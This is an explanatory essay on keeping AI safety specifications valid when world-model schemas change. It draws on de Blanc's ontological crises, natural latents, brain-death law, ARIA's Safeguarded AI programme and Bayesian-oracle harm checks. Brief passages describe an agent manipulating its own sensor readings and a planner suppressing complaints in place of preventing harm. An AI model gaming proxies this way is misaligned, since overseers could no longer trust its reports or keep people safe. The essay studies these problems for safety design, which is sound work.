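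Converting data to one form and back again can lose information for the same reason. If the engineers pull 25 and 15 back into the old schema, they get 40, but pushing 40 forward gives two unknowns instead of the original values. Spivak shows that every such round trip recovers the original data only when the map is an *equivalence*, meaning roughly that the two schemas can express the same information. A revision that introduces a real distinction is never an equivalence, because the old schema can't express that distinction.

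### Whether software can find the map

Spivak starts from a map already chosen, whereas de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tries to compute one. The paper considers an agent that improves its own model of the world and finds that its goal no longer makes sense in the new terms. In de Blanc's example, programmers tell an agent to keep a region at a certain temperature, which they define by the motion of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

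He rejects avoiding the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes, because people care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy for it that the agent may try to manipulate. A waterworks specification about sensor readings would have the same weakness.

His method applies to models with a finite number of states. It starts with an old set of states $O_0$, a new set $O_1$, and a utility function $U$ that assigns a value to each old state. It then looks for a function $f$ from $O_1$ to $O_0$ and gives each new state $s$ the value $U(f(s))$. The satisfaction condition uses the same direction, since it interprets new structures in old terms. The function may be uncertain, in which case it maps each new state to a probability distribution over old ones.

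To find $f$, de Blanc also introduces a function $g$ in the other direction, from old states to new ones, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. If we want to predict the effect of an action in the new model, we should be able to translate the current state into the old model with $f$, let the old model take a step, and translate the result back with $g$. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. Let $T^x$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $x$, and $A$ the table of probabilities for sensor readings in each state, with a subscript for the model. A program then minimises

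$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, g\,T_0^x f) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, f\,T_1^x g) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 f) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 g),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words, since the printed formula multiplies matrices whose sizes don't match.)

He tested this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it learns that there are really five squares. The best of ten runs produced this map:

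| New square | Corresponding old square |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The agent should therefore go to the right end of the longer corridor. This answer is sensible, but the goal was on a square that the agent could recognise by sight. Suppose the programmers had instead forbidden the third of the four squares. The new fourth square would then be forbidden, and the middle one would be forbidden with probability 0.496. A safety specification has to either allow or forbid each state, so somebody would have to decide whether to forbid the middle square. The cautious choice is to forbid it too.

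When the program translates the middle square to the four-state model and back, only 27.6 per cent of the probability returns to that square, and almost all the rest goes to its two neighbours. de Blanc describes the round trip as close to an identity, which is too generous for this square. Some loss is unavoidable, because four states aren't enough to fully distinguish five.

He calls the method ad hoc, says that it isn't computationally tractable for large models, and reports that the search found several local optima (solutions that no small change improves). Gracia and Lahijanian's model of four rooms had 20,737 states. To match it with a revised model of the same size, the program would have to fill in two tables of about 430 million entries each. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions don't change, but a utility that revises its schema to split chromium in two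 will probably buy an instrument that measures the hexavalent form.

If the utility's only instrument measures total chromium, the best match for a new state is the old state that predicts the same total, so the method tends towards reading A. It cannot account for the greater toxicity of hexavalent chromium unless the model includes residents' health. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how people label their states. That is reasonable for an agent whose model nobody can read, but in a guaranteed-safe system the labels and the reasons behind them are the best evidence of what the overseers meant.

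### Asking the overseers

Software can still help people choose between two maps by finding states on which the maps disagree, as it could with two definitions of a toxic dose. The two chromium mixtures in the first table are such states, and together they separate all three readings. If the overseers object only to the mixture of 48 and 5, they want A. If they object only to the mixture of 25 and 15, they want C. If they accept both, B fits, and if they reject both, they could impose A and C together. Finding such states is easier than finding a kind of thing that the schema omits, because the new schema already contains both forms of chromium. But software can compare only maps that somebody has proposed.

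The overseers may also have had no earlier intention that settles the choice between A and C, for instance if they had never heard of hexavalent chromium when they approved the limit. The choice is then a new decision about acceptable risk, and it needs the same deliberation as the original limit. Developers shouldn't treat it as a technical detail of the revision.

When the overseers can't decide, the cautious choice is to require the AI to satisfy every candidate reading. For chromium this means A and C, since B follows from A. This restricts the AI more, but the water is safe on every reading. The approach doesn't work for every sentence in a specification. Suppose the utility must issue a warning exactly when chromium exceeds 50. At 48 and 5, reading A requires a warning and reading C forbids one, so no policy can satisfy both.

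### A fixed language for changing schemas

ARIA's programme aims to build tools for this work. Its *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024) asked researchers for mathematical languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. It also asked for "version control", meaning incremental updates or patches to all three. The languages are to share the meta-ontology that Dalrymple proposed.

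In her 2026 thesis, Ammann describes the meta-ontology as a common foundation for many existing modelling languages, such as differential equations and Petri nets (diagrams of how a system's resources are used up and produced). It should handle discrete and continuous systems, and both ordinary probabilities and the Knightian uncertainty that credal sets represent. She compares this ambition to the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd published in 1970 and which became the basis for the database language SQL. The comparison suggests that the meta-ontology would fix how people write models but not what they include, just as SQL fixes how people declare a table and its columns but not which tables they should have. A utility could have added a column for hexavalent chromium to an SQL database at any time, but only if somebody had thought to include it.

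A common language would make schema maps easier to write, because the old and new schemas would be objects of the same type. CatColab, a modelling tool from the Topos Institute, gives some idea of what working in such a language might be like. Its users first choose a logic, such as the logic of database schemas, and then write a model in it. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) describes a release that lets users combine models in any of the tool's logics by identifying the variables that the models share. For example, a model of the pipes and a model of the treatment plant could share a variable for chromium. If the plant's team then split that variable in two, someone would have to supply a map before the models could be combined again. Topos Institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025) lists specifications, and help in verifying that a design meets them, among CatColab's planned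 features.

Ammann also wants a store that keeps models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text. Its users, many of them AI agents, would work on separate copies and merge their changes later. The store could reject any change submitted without a proof, so every theorem in it would be true as long as the proof checker and the axioms were correct. It would check only the parts affected by a change. If two changes conflicted, it would identify the constraint they violated.

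Suppose one agent splits chromium into two forms while another, working on its own copy, lowers the chromium limit from 50 to 25. Ordinary version control might accept both changes because they affect different lines, leaving the specification with a limit for a substance that is no longer in the schema. The structured store should report that the limit refers to a missing term. Someone must then apply the lower limit through the schema map. It becomes a total of 25 under reading A but a hexavalent level of 5 under reading C, so the choice of map also affects later edits. The store should therefore keep the map, and the reasons for choosing it, alongside the two schemas.

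The store can detect only changes that somebody enters. Suppose the town's laboratory switches from measuring total chromium to measuring only the hexavalent form, but still reports the result as "chromium". A household's figure falls from 40 to 15, well below the old limit of 50. Nobody has edited the schema, so there is nothing to rebase, and every proof in the store remains valid. The engineers could guard against this by recording the laboratory's method with each measurement, so that a change of method would count as an edit. Recording the method wouldn't have caught the open basin, which went into the records as an ordinary Reservoir.

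## Which entities can be expected to survive revision

Engineers would have fewer schema maps to choose and fewer proofs to repair if they built the schema from kinds that later scientists will also need. Nitrate looks like one. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offers a mathematical test for such concepts.

Some evidence suggests that different minds often arrive at the same concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have singled out most of the things it could refer to. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and engineers can sometimes merge two networks into one that works. But this doesn't guarantee that a particular concept will translate between models, because two models can make identical predictions and have nothing in common internally.

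### Two conditions for a concept that translates

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same surroundings. The models agree in their predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different *latent variables*, which are quantities that a model uses without anyone observing them directly. Alice wants to be sure that her latent $\Lambda$ is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. Wentworth and Lorell call $\Lambda$ a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

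- *Mediation*: $\Lambda$ accounts for everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common, so that $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- *Redundancy*: each observable is enough by itself to determine $\Lambda$, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

Suppose a house has either a lead pipe or a plastic one, and an inspector samples its water in spring and autumn. Each report records whether the water contained lead and whether it was raining. Only lead pipes put lead in the water, and the rain is random. Alice explains the reports by the material of the pipe. The material is a natural latent because she can infer it from either report alone and, once she knows it, the spring report doesn't help her predict the autumn one.

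Bob, who has never thought about pipes, explains the reports by the year the house was built. This works if local builders all switched from lead to plastic in the same year, and Alice can then work out the material from the year. If some owners have since replaced their pipes, the year no longer determines the material, but it also no longer explains why the two reports always agree about lead. Bob has to add something to his model, and whatever he adds must determine what the pipe is made of.

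The proof follows the same reasoning. Bob's latent must account for everything the two observables share, and both contain $\Lambda$, so his latent must determine it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, among latents that satisfy mediation, only natural ones have this guarantee. Bob could use either the spring report or the autumn report as his latent, because each trivially accounts for what the two share. Anything Alice can recover from every latent Bob could choose must therefore be in both reports. "The pipe's material and the spring weather" fails because the autumn report doesn't include the spring weather.

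Measurements are noisy, so the conditions rarely hold exactly. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects", which one per cent of noise is enough to destroy. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows for this. If each observable leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda$, and Bob's latent satisfies mediation to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits, then Bob's latent leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.)

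In their example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. On average, the second batch leaves her with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, so knowing the bias must leave no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

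Even approximate natural latents do not always exist. According to *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026), there is in general no single thing that two variables share. Engineers would have to look for natural latents case by case, and some of the concepts they need may not correspond to one.

### What the theorem does for an old specification

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the conditions to check whether their concepts will outlast their theories. If the old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and the new theory explains all the interactions between those parts, then the new theory can express every natural latent of the old one. General relativity retains Newtonian gravity in roughly this way.

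The theorem applies quite well to chromium. Suppose the laboratory used to measure total chromium in two samples from one well-mixed tank. Either sample reveals the total in the tank, and the total explains why the samples agree. A chemist who later models the trivalent and hexavalent forms separately must be able to recover the total, and she can, by adding them. So the old term keeps the meaning it has under reading A. But she can't work out from the total how much of the chromium is hexavalent, the form that poisons people. The theorem ensures that she can recover what the old term referred to, but that may not be what the overseers cared about.

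The theorem also assumes that both models make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. They may disagree about everything else, so many discoveries leave the assumption intact, but near agreement about $X_1$ and $X_2$ is not enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with a channel that carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$, so about 50 bits of evidence would convert either person to the other's view. The message is very nearly a natural latent for Alice. Bob's natural latent is empty because he thinks the input and output have nothing in common, so the two latents differ by a million bits.

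The post gives a partial repair, a way of constructing the latents that keeps them similar when the models are similar, though the bound weakens as the number of variables grows. A commenter doubted that the result needed repairing, since one short paper about a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, and perhaps a good theory of concepts should allow for this. That seems right about science, but it means that a single finding can leave a specification with a term that has no role in the new model.

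### Boundaries around people

davidad hopes that the main concept in a safety specification will be one of the stable ones. Besides assuming that people can understand a sufficient set of safety features, his Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis says that technology within the reach of present science can keep those features near zero. (During an initial period in which the AI builds infrastructure on a planetary scale, only the difference made by its own actions would count.) davidad is optimistic about this largely because of work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on *boundaries*, such as the membrane of a cell or the skin of a person. *A list of core AI safety problems* likewise asks for safety criteria that include "not violating the natural boundaries of humans".

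Critch's formal idea is roughly that a boundary screens off the inside from the outside. Let $V_t$ be the state of the inside at time $t$, $B_t$ the state of the boundary and $E_t$ the state of everything else. Then

$$I(V_{t+1};\, E_t \mid V_t, B_t) \approx 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity tells us about another. If we know the state of a person's body and of its surface, the rest of the world tells us almost nothing more about what the body will do a moment later. This is a kind of mediation, with the surface and the body's earlier state as the mediator. It also requires no list of human values, and it applies to a bacterium as well as to a person.

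In the waterworks example, the verifier would miss by-product X even if the rule were "Nothing harmful may cross a person's boundary." The rule covers X without naming it, so its wording wouldn't have to change to include X. But the verifier checks the rule in the world model, so it can't detect X crossing a boundary until the model includes X.

The rule also needs the word "harmful", because clean water, food, medicine and speech cross the same boundary as X. It probably needs "consent" too, because a surgeon cuts through the skin with the patient's agreement. An AI that shuts off a town's water harms people without sending anything across their boundaries. To cover this case, davidad proposes that the specification also guarantee a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to live at least as well as before. The specification then needs several terms besides "boundary",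 and they are harder to define.

### Two schemas with long records

The case for stable kinds so far is mostly theoretical, but databases provide a record of how often working schemas change. *Schema Evolution in Wikipedia* (Curino, Moon and colleagues, 2008) studied MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia. Between April 2003 and November 2007, its developers published 171 versions of the database schema, which grew from 17 tables to 34 and from 100 columns to 242.

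A stored query, like a safety specification, uses the terms of one schema and may stop working under the next. Curino and colleagues ran queries from the August 2004 release on every later version.

| What they tested on later versions | Result |
|---|---|
| 74 query templates (queries without their specific values) | 22% still ran on the last version |
| 4,175 individual queries | 2.9% still ran on the last version |
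| 133 probes, each reading a single column | At most 32% failed |

These figures are less discouraging than they look for anyone who hopes to write a specification once, because a single revision disabled more than 70 per cent of the templates. It changed only how the database stores past versions of articles, and articles still had past versions afterwards. About 40 per cent of the revisions adjusted indexes or keys, mostly for speed, and about 9 per cent undid an earlier change. When the researchers broke the substantive changes down into 269 elementary operations, 81 per cent added, dropped or renamed a column. Four operations merged two tables, and none divided the rows of one table between two new ones, which is what the waterworks engineers do when they split Reservoir into Covered Tank and Open Basin.

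Most of these changes were made for programmers' convenience, so they don't show that the kinds themselves are unstable. They do show that rebasing can take a lot of work even when nobody has discovered anything. The study also counts only queries that fail to run. A query that runs but now means something else would count as a success, although for a safety specification this is more dangerous than a query that fails.

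Scientific schemas are a better test, because their maintainers revise them partly to keep up with discoveries. The Gene Ontology is a shared vocabulary for what genes do. When biologists find that certain genes are unusually active in a disease, they check which of its terms apply to those genes more often than chance would predict. In *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018) repeated this analysis on the same 104 sets of disease genes, drawn from more than 23,000 human samples, using yearly versions of the ontology from 2004 to 2015.

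For influenza, the 2004 version produced four significant terms, none of them about immunity or the response to a stimulus, while the 2015 version produced 112. For pancreatic cancer, the count rose from 0 to 81.

Tomczak and colleagues also tested separately the effects of changes to the ontology, which contains the terms and the relations between them, and to the *annotations*, which record which genes fall under which terms. They measured each result's overlap with the 2015 result by dividing the number of terms on both lists by the number on at least one. The median overlap was 0.27 with the 2004 ontology and recent annotations, and between 0.04 and 0.10 with a recent ontology and annotations from 2010 or earlier. New facts about genes therefore changed the results even more than revisions to the ontology did.

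One term shows how the two causes combine. Scientists had known since 1981 that an infected body produces interferon-gamma, but the ontology had no term for the response to it until March 2008. Curators then listed only 15 genes under the term until 2011, and it became significant for influenza in 2012, when the number rose to 87. Adding By-product to the waterworks engineers' schema may likewise protect nobody for years, until chemists work out which compounds belong under it.

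*A review on Gene Ontology evaluations*, however, describes an earlier study by Groß and colleagues in which results were surprisingly stable if a closely related term counted as a match. Tomczak and colleagues reply that the study used only two datasets and covered at most four years, whereas small yearly changes add up over a decade. Their own analysis did not count related terms as matches, so their overlap figures probably overstate the change, but related terms can't explain the difference between 4 and 112. A safety limit also can't rely on a near match, since a limit on trivalent chromium doesn't protect anyone from the hexavalent form.

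Over the period, the ontology's two most informative branches gained 23,249 terms, while curators replaced 2,356 with other terms. So the old terms mostly survived, and the usual defect was a missing term that biologists needed. This supports the view that well-chosen kinds last, but not that an ontology will already include all the kinds it needs.

### How ventilators divided death

Some kinds change because of an invention. Before mechanical ventilation, doctors declared people dead when their heartbeat and breathing had stopped for good, and courts accepted this test. Nobody needed a separate test for the brain, because a brain without blood dies within minutes. A person whose whole brain has stopped also can't breathe, so the heart soon stops too.

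Until the 1950s, "dead" was close to a natural latent, because checking either the heart or the brain after a short delay was enough to tell whether someone had died. Ventilators then allowed hospitals to supply oxygen to patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. These patients' hearts kept beating, so the two signs no longer matched.

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting such patients as dead. Kansas passed the first American statute on the matter in 1970. The Uniform Determination of Death Act followed in 1981 as a model law, and most American states have adopted it in some form. Under the Act, a person is dead if either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped.

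The law had used one word, "dead", to settle several questions, including when doctors may remove organs, when heirs inherit and when an assault becomes a homicide. In a California homicide case in 1974, the defence argued that surgeons had killed the victim by removing his beating heart for a transplant. The judge instructed the jury that the victim was already dead before the surgery. New Jersey lets people refuse the brain criterion on religious grounds, so a patient can be legally dead in California and alive in New Jersey. This happened to Jahi McMath, a girl whom doctors declared dead in California in 2013 and again in New Jersey in 2018.

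Cases like hers are very rare, so measuring naturalness by average uncertainty gives them almost no weight. Suppose one person in a million with a beating heart has permanently lost all brain function. Knowing that someone's heart is beating then leaves only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about whether their brain has any function, so "alive" still counts as an excellent natural latent. Yet legislators had to rewrite the law because of those few patients. The waterworks specification, which allows a one-in-a-million chance of harm, depends on equally rare cases.

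### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher associated with the Vienna Circle, argued in 1945 that every empirical term can run into trouble of this kind. He called this *open texture*. We can define gold by every test chemists know and still not know whether to call a substance gold if it passes them all but gives off a new sort of radiation. No definition of an empirical term covers every case, because nobody can list all the ways the world might turn out.

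Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. The word "toxic" is vague when applied to a dose of nitrate because it doesn't specify how much methaemoglobin the dose must produce. The overseers can remove that vagueness by setting a threshold, but they can't remove open texture in advance because it involves cases they haven't thought of.

Physical kinds also have open texture. Chemists had treated atomic weight as a fixed property of each element, but early in the twentieth century they found that lead from uranium ores had a lower atomic weight than ordinary lead. They then defined elements by the charge of the nucleus, and lead turned out to have several forms, called isotopes. But the stable isotopes of lead are chemically almost identical and equally poisonous, so this revision would not have required any change to a limit on lead in drinking water.

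Waismann's argument is therefore consistent with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, under which a concept will translate as long as both models make the same predictions about the chosen observables. Open texture concerns events to which those predictions gave almost no probability. How much trouble it causes depends on how likely such events are and on whether the newly separated cases differ in a way people care about, as a patient on a ventilator and a healthy person do but lead's isotopes mostly do not.

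### Person, harm and consent

The most important terms in a safety specification are more like "death" than "lead" (the metal). We apply each one based on several signs that normally occur together, but no law of physics guarantees that they will.

| Term | Signs that normally go together | What could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Nuclear charge, chemical behaviour, toxicity | Very little |
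| Person | A human body, one continuous set of memories, the ability to object | A working copy of someone's mind in a computer |
| Harm | Injury, distress, a wish that it hadn't happened | A drug that leaves people damaged and content |
| Consent | Saying yes, understanding the question, freedom from pressure | A request so well designed that nearly everyone agrees without understanding it |

Some parts of these terms are more likely to survive revision than others. A specification for a waterworks can define harm by the level of lead in a child's blood. That definition covers only one harm, but it will probably mean the same thing in thirty years. "Consent" has no comparable physical measure. Even a person's boundaries are uncertain in some cases. Gut bacteria help turn nitrate into nitrite, and a definition has to place them inside or outside the person. Brain implants that store memories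 on a distant server would be harder to place.

An AI that invents things would make these terms harder to apply than ordinary history does, partly because inventions would arrive faster. Legislators had well over a decade between the first modern ventilators and the first statute on brain death. Goodhart's law is another reason. If the specification measures harm by complaints, stopping people from complaining may be easier than keeping them well, so the planner's search tends to find policies under which complaints no longer track harm.

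Naturalness is a property of a probability distribution, and a new policy changes the distribution. Complaints may be a good guide to injury under the policies that utilities have used so far and a useless one under the AI's plan. Engineers can check for this if the world model contains more than one sign of the same thing. For two signs $X_1$ and $X_2$ with readings $f_1$ and $f_2$, they could require the verifier to show that

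$$P_\pi\big(f_1(X_1) \neq f_2(X_2)\big) \le \delta$$

under the proposed policy $\pi$, where $\delta$ is small enough for the rare cases to matter. If a policy would make complaints fall while hospital admissions rose, it would fail this test.

The test would be too strict as an absolute rule, because it would have prohibited the ventilator, which separated heartbeat from brain function and has saved many lives. A policy that fails the test should instead go back to the overseers, who would have to decide what they mean by the term before the AI acts. The schema also has to include the signs. Doctors in 1940 could have named heartbeat and brain function, but nobody can yet say which signs of consent will matter once an AI has found new ways to obtain it.

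## Proposals that narrow the domain or loosen the schema

Nobody can list every sign of consent or every compound that might form in a reservoir, but designers can avoid some of this work. They can limit guarantees to systems that people built, since the makers decided what kinds of things those systems contain. Or they can give up the single schema and let an AI weigh many theories of the world, each with its own account of what kinds of things exist.

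### ARIA's move to cybersecurity

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has narrowed its domain, but not because of problems with schemas. It began with three strands: tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning to produce AI systems that could use those tools, and applications in which software controls physical processes. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, the programme cancelled its selection of teams for the main phase of the machine-learning strand. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that many of the skills the strand was meant to develop would soon emerge without it, and that the programme would more likely than not have selected no team.

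The programme moved the £18 million intended for this work to the tools. It also dropped a planned call for physical applications, although existing projects will finish. In one of them, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director. In her May 2026 thesis, she made cybersecurity the first focus of the applications.

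Ammann says the programme changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme therefore turned to making society more resilient. ARIA adds that its earlier plan depended on the possibility that developers would not release high-risk AI openly, and that events had ruled this out. Dalrymple also wanted results sooner, and engineers get feedback faster in information technology than in physical industries.

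None of these reasons is a failed attempt to model a power grid, so the change is not evidence against world models of physical systems. It does mean the programme will produce less evidence about them before it ends in late 2027. Ammann still lists water and wastewater operations among possible later applications.

ARIA opened the cybersecurity call in May 2026 with £20 million and has since chosen eight projects, which share £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under the call, teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify a component for six weeks, a separate red team attacks it for a week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the current round for further teams closes on 31 October 2026.

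### Why software has clearer kinds

In the call, ARIA limits its main claim to "pure cyber", which it defines as operations that attackers carry out by sending bits through wires. It argues that the ways of attacking a system in this way are bounded and that engineers could in principle describe them all. If engineers prove that a program stays within its specification whatever bits arrive, an attacker has no unintended behaviour to find.

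This is plausible because people decide what kinds of things software handles. For example, a published standard defines the messages of TLS 1.3, a protocol that protects much of the traffic on the web. One of ARIA's suggested targets is a server with a proof that it either processes an input according to this standard or rejects it. The schema covers every possible input because the server can treat any message of an unknown type as an error and reject it. A waterworks can't use such a rule, because it can't reject a chemical reaction that is missing from its schema.

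Stipulated kinds are also easier to keep stable. When a standards body adds a message type, it publishes a new version, so engineers know to update their specification. When the waterworks began to draw from an open basin, nobody announced that the meaning of "Reservoir" had changed.

Software proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. As evidence that AI can reduce this work, ARIA cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications for which language models had to write programs with proofs. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. The models were given the specifications, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they can decide what to specify.

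### How hardware and users bring back undeclared kinds

ARIA's definition of pure cyber excludes attacks that trick people, exploit a badly configured system, corrupt a supplier's software or measure physical side effects such as power use. In its call, ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost of cyberattacks, so even if the proofs fully succeeded in this domain, they would not cover the attacks that cause most of the damage.

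Some of what the schema lacks comes from hardware. In a typical model of a computer's memory, each address holds whatever the program last wrote there. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could change the contents of some addresses by repeatedly accessing nearby ones, an effect called Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in cells, and the repeated accesses make neighbouring cells leak charge. A schema that includes addresses and values but not charge can't describe the cause.

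ARIA wants to extend proofs from source code to hardware, which would close some of these gaps, but engineers often lack the formal language to start on this. The documents that define a processor's instructions run to hundreds of pages of prose, and engineers find ambiguities in them when two implementations behave differently.

Another suggested target is the control software for a private network built with WireGuard, a tool for encrypted connections. The proof would show that only authorised devices can reach the resources the access policy allows them. ARIA treats the issuing of identities as a trusted input. Suppose a caller persuades the help desk to register his laptop as an employee's. The laptop is then an authorised device, and the software gives it access, which is consistent with the theorem. The overseers presumably meant "authorised" to exclude him, but the model doesn't represent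 the caller or his lie.

ARIA acknowledges this sort of limit in another of the call's examples, a system that passes every output of an AI through a series of checks. A proof would establish that no output can bypass the checks, but not that they detect dangerous outputs, so ARIA calls the claim "structural" instead of "semantic". ARIA also acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may omit real attacks, so it pays for a red team.

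This narrower approach offers a town's water supply limited protection. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections to critical infrastructure, including water systems. It could stop outsiders from sending commands to the pumps. An authorised command to raise the dose could still produce by-product X, because the firewall's specification covers who sends a command but not the chemical effects.

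### Agents built on a human-written ontology

Office procedures are another domain in which people define the kinds of things that exist. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, presents Agentic Redux, a design for coordinating several AI agents in this domain. The main problem it addresses can arise when two agents share a budget of $100,000 and one is due to pay $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either payment is acceptable alone, but if both agents check only their own records and pay at the same time, they overspend by $5,000.

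Agentic Redux prevents this by giving one program, the *meta-agent*, sole power to change the shared records:

1. Each agent sees only the part of the records that it needs for its job, and proposes a change.
2. The meta-agent works out what the records would look like after the change.
3. It tests the result against a fixed list of *invariants*, which are conditions that must always hold.
4. If every invariant holds, it makes the change. Otherwise it rejects the proposal or refers it to a person, depending on which invariant failed.
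5. It adds one entry to a permanent log.

Sterling first proves that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every state the system can reach, whatever the language models propose and in whatever order. The proof is by induction, since no change happens without passing the test. However, a human supervisor may approve a change that violates an invariant, and the theorem then no longer applies. The second theorem guarantees that each decision adds exactly one entry to the log, with the reason for any refusal, and that nobody alters an entry afterwards. Sterling reports that a language model wrote about 90 per cent of the appendix that contains the proofs, and that earlier versions had errors, but the central argument is simple enough to check without the appendix.

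An expert provides the schema by describing the domain in Basic Formal Ontology, a general scheme with categories such as lasting things, processes and roles. A language model then derives the agents' jobs and the invariants from this description. Sterling divides the work this way because studies have found language models worse than people at creating ontologies but better at reasoning with existing ones. In one study, models couldn't organise well-structured gibberish into an ontology. Sterling concludes that models do well where people have documented the domain thoroughly. If so, a machine that helps to write a world model will be least reliable at adding a kind of thing that nobody has described.

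The main case study is about whether Arizona's public health insurance will pay for a drug test. Patients who have gone more than 90 days without a positive result may have three detailed tests in 90 days. Those whose last positive result was within 30 days may have one every seven days. Suppose a patient in the first group has a negative detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March a quick test detects opioids, and the clinic orders a detailed test to confirm it. A billing clerk with old records expects the insurer to pay. But the insurer won't, because the positive result has moved the patient to the second group and the last detailed test was only three days earlier. The meta-agent has the current billing and clinical records, so it can catch the mistake.

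The rule counts days since the last positive test, so the answer about payment is correct even if the quick test was wrong. The insurer can stipulate the kind "positive test", but a relapse depends on what the patient did, so a statement that the patient had relapsed would be false if the test was wrong. Sterling leaves the response to a relapse to a doctor, as the regulations require.

The second case study, on disclosing security flaws, has an invariant that each identification number must belong to exactly one flaw. But if a team enters the same flaw twice and each entry gets its own number, the invariant still holds, much as the standby pump passed every check under two names. Publishing one entry could then reveal a flaw that the other entry lists as secret.

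Sterling explicitly excludes badly specified invariants from the guarantee, since the system will enforce a bad rule as strictly as a good one. The guarantee also doesn't cover the recording of outside facts. To find missing rules, Sterling suggests following a patient or a security flaw through the whole life cycle and checking at each step whether the invariants block everything the expert would forbid. This audit is sensible, but it covers only the records' fields, which are fixed before the system starts.

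### Keeping many theories

An AI that works with chemistry or medicine can't rely on stipulated kinds. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose that such an AI keep many theories, adjust their probabilities as data arrive, and reject an action if a sufficiently plausible theory predicts harm. They compare this to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the correct member is in the minority. If all the members are equally credible, the safe course is to follow whoever predicts the greatest risk; otherwise, the calculation should account for how plausible each theory is.

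Let $D$ be the data so far, and let $P(\tau)$ and $P(\tau \mid D)$ be the prior and posterior probabilities of a theory $\tau$. Each theory gives a probability of harm, $P(H{=}1 \mid x, \tau, D)$, where $x$ is the present situation together with a proposed action. Bengio and colleagues choose the "cautious" theory $\tilde\tau$ that maximizes the product of posterior and harm probability, and use that theory's harm probability as the risk estimate.

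Suppose the waterworks AI proposes a higher dose, and three theories remain. (The numbers are invented.)

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the listed contaminants matter | about 0.99 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 |
| The dose also loosens lead in old pipes | about 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 |
| The dose reacts with leaves to form a poison | 0.000002 | 0.3 | 0.0000006 |

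The average risk is the sum of the products, about 0.0000008, just within the specification's limit of one in a million. The third theory is the cautious one, with a risk of 0.3, so the AI may not raise the dose. A drawback of this caution is that an almost certainly false theory can block an action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough independent observations from a fixed distribution, the true theory $\tau^*$ satisfies

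$$P(H{=}1 \mid x, \tau^*, D) \;\le\; P(H{=}1 \mid x, \tilde\tau, D).$$

With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. The cautious theory's posterior is then no higher than the true theory's, but its posterior times its harm probability is at least as large, so its harm probability must be at least as high. However, the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and its main assumption fails for a waterworks, because today's dose affects tomorrow's readings.

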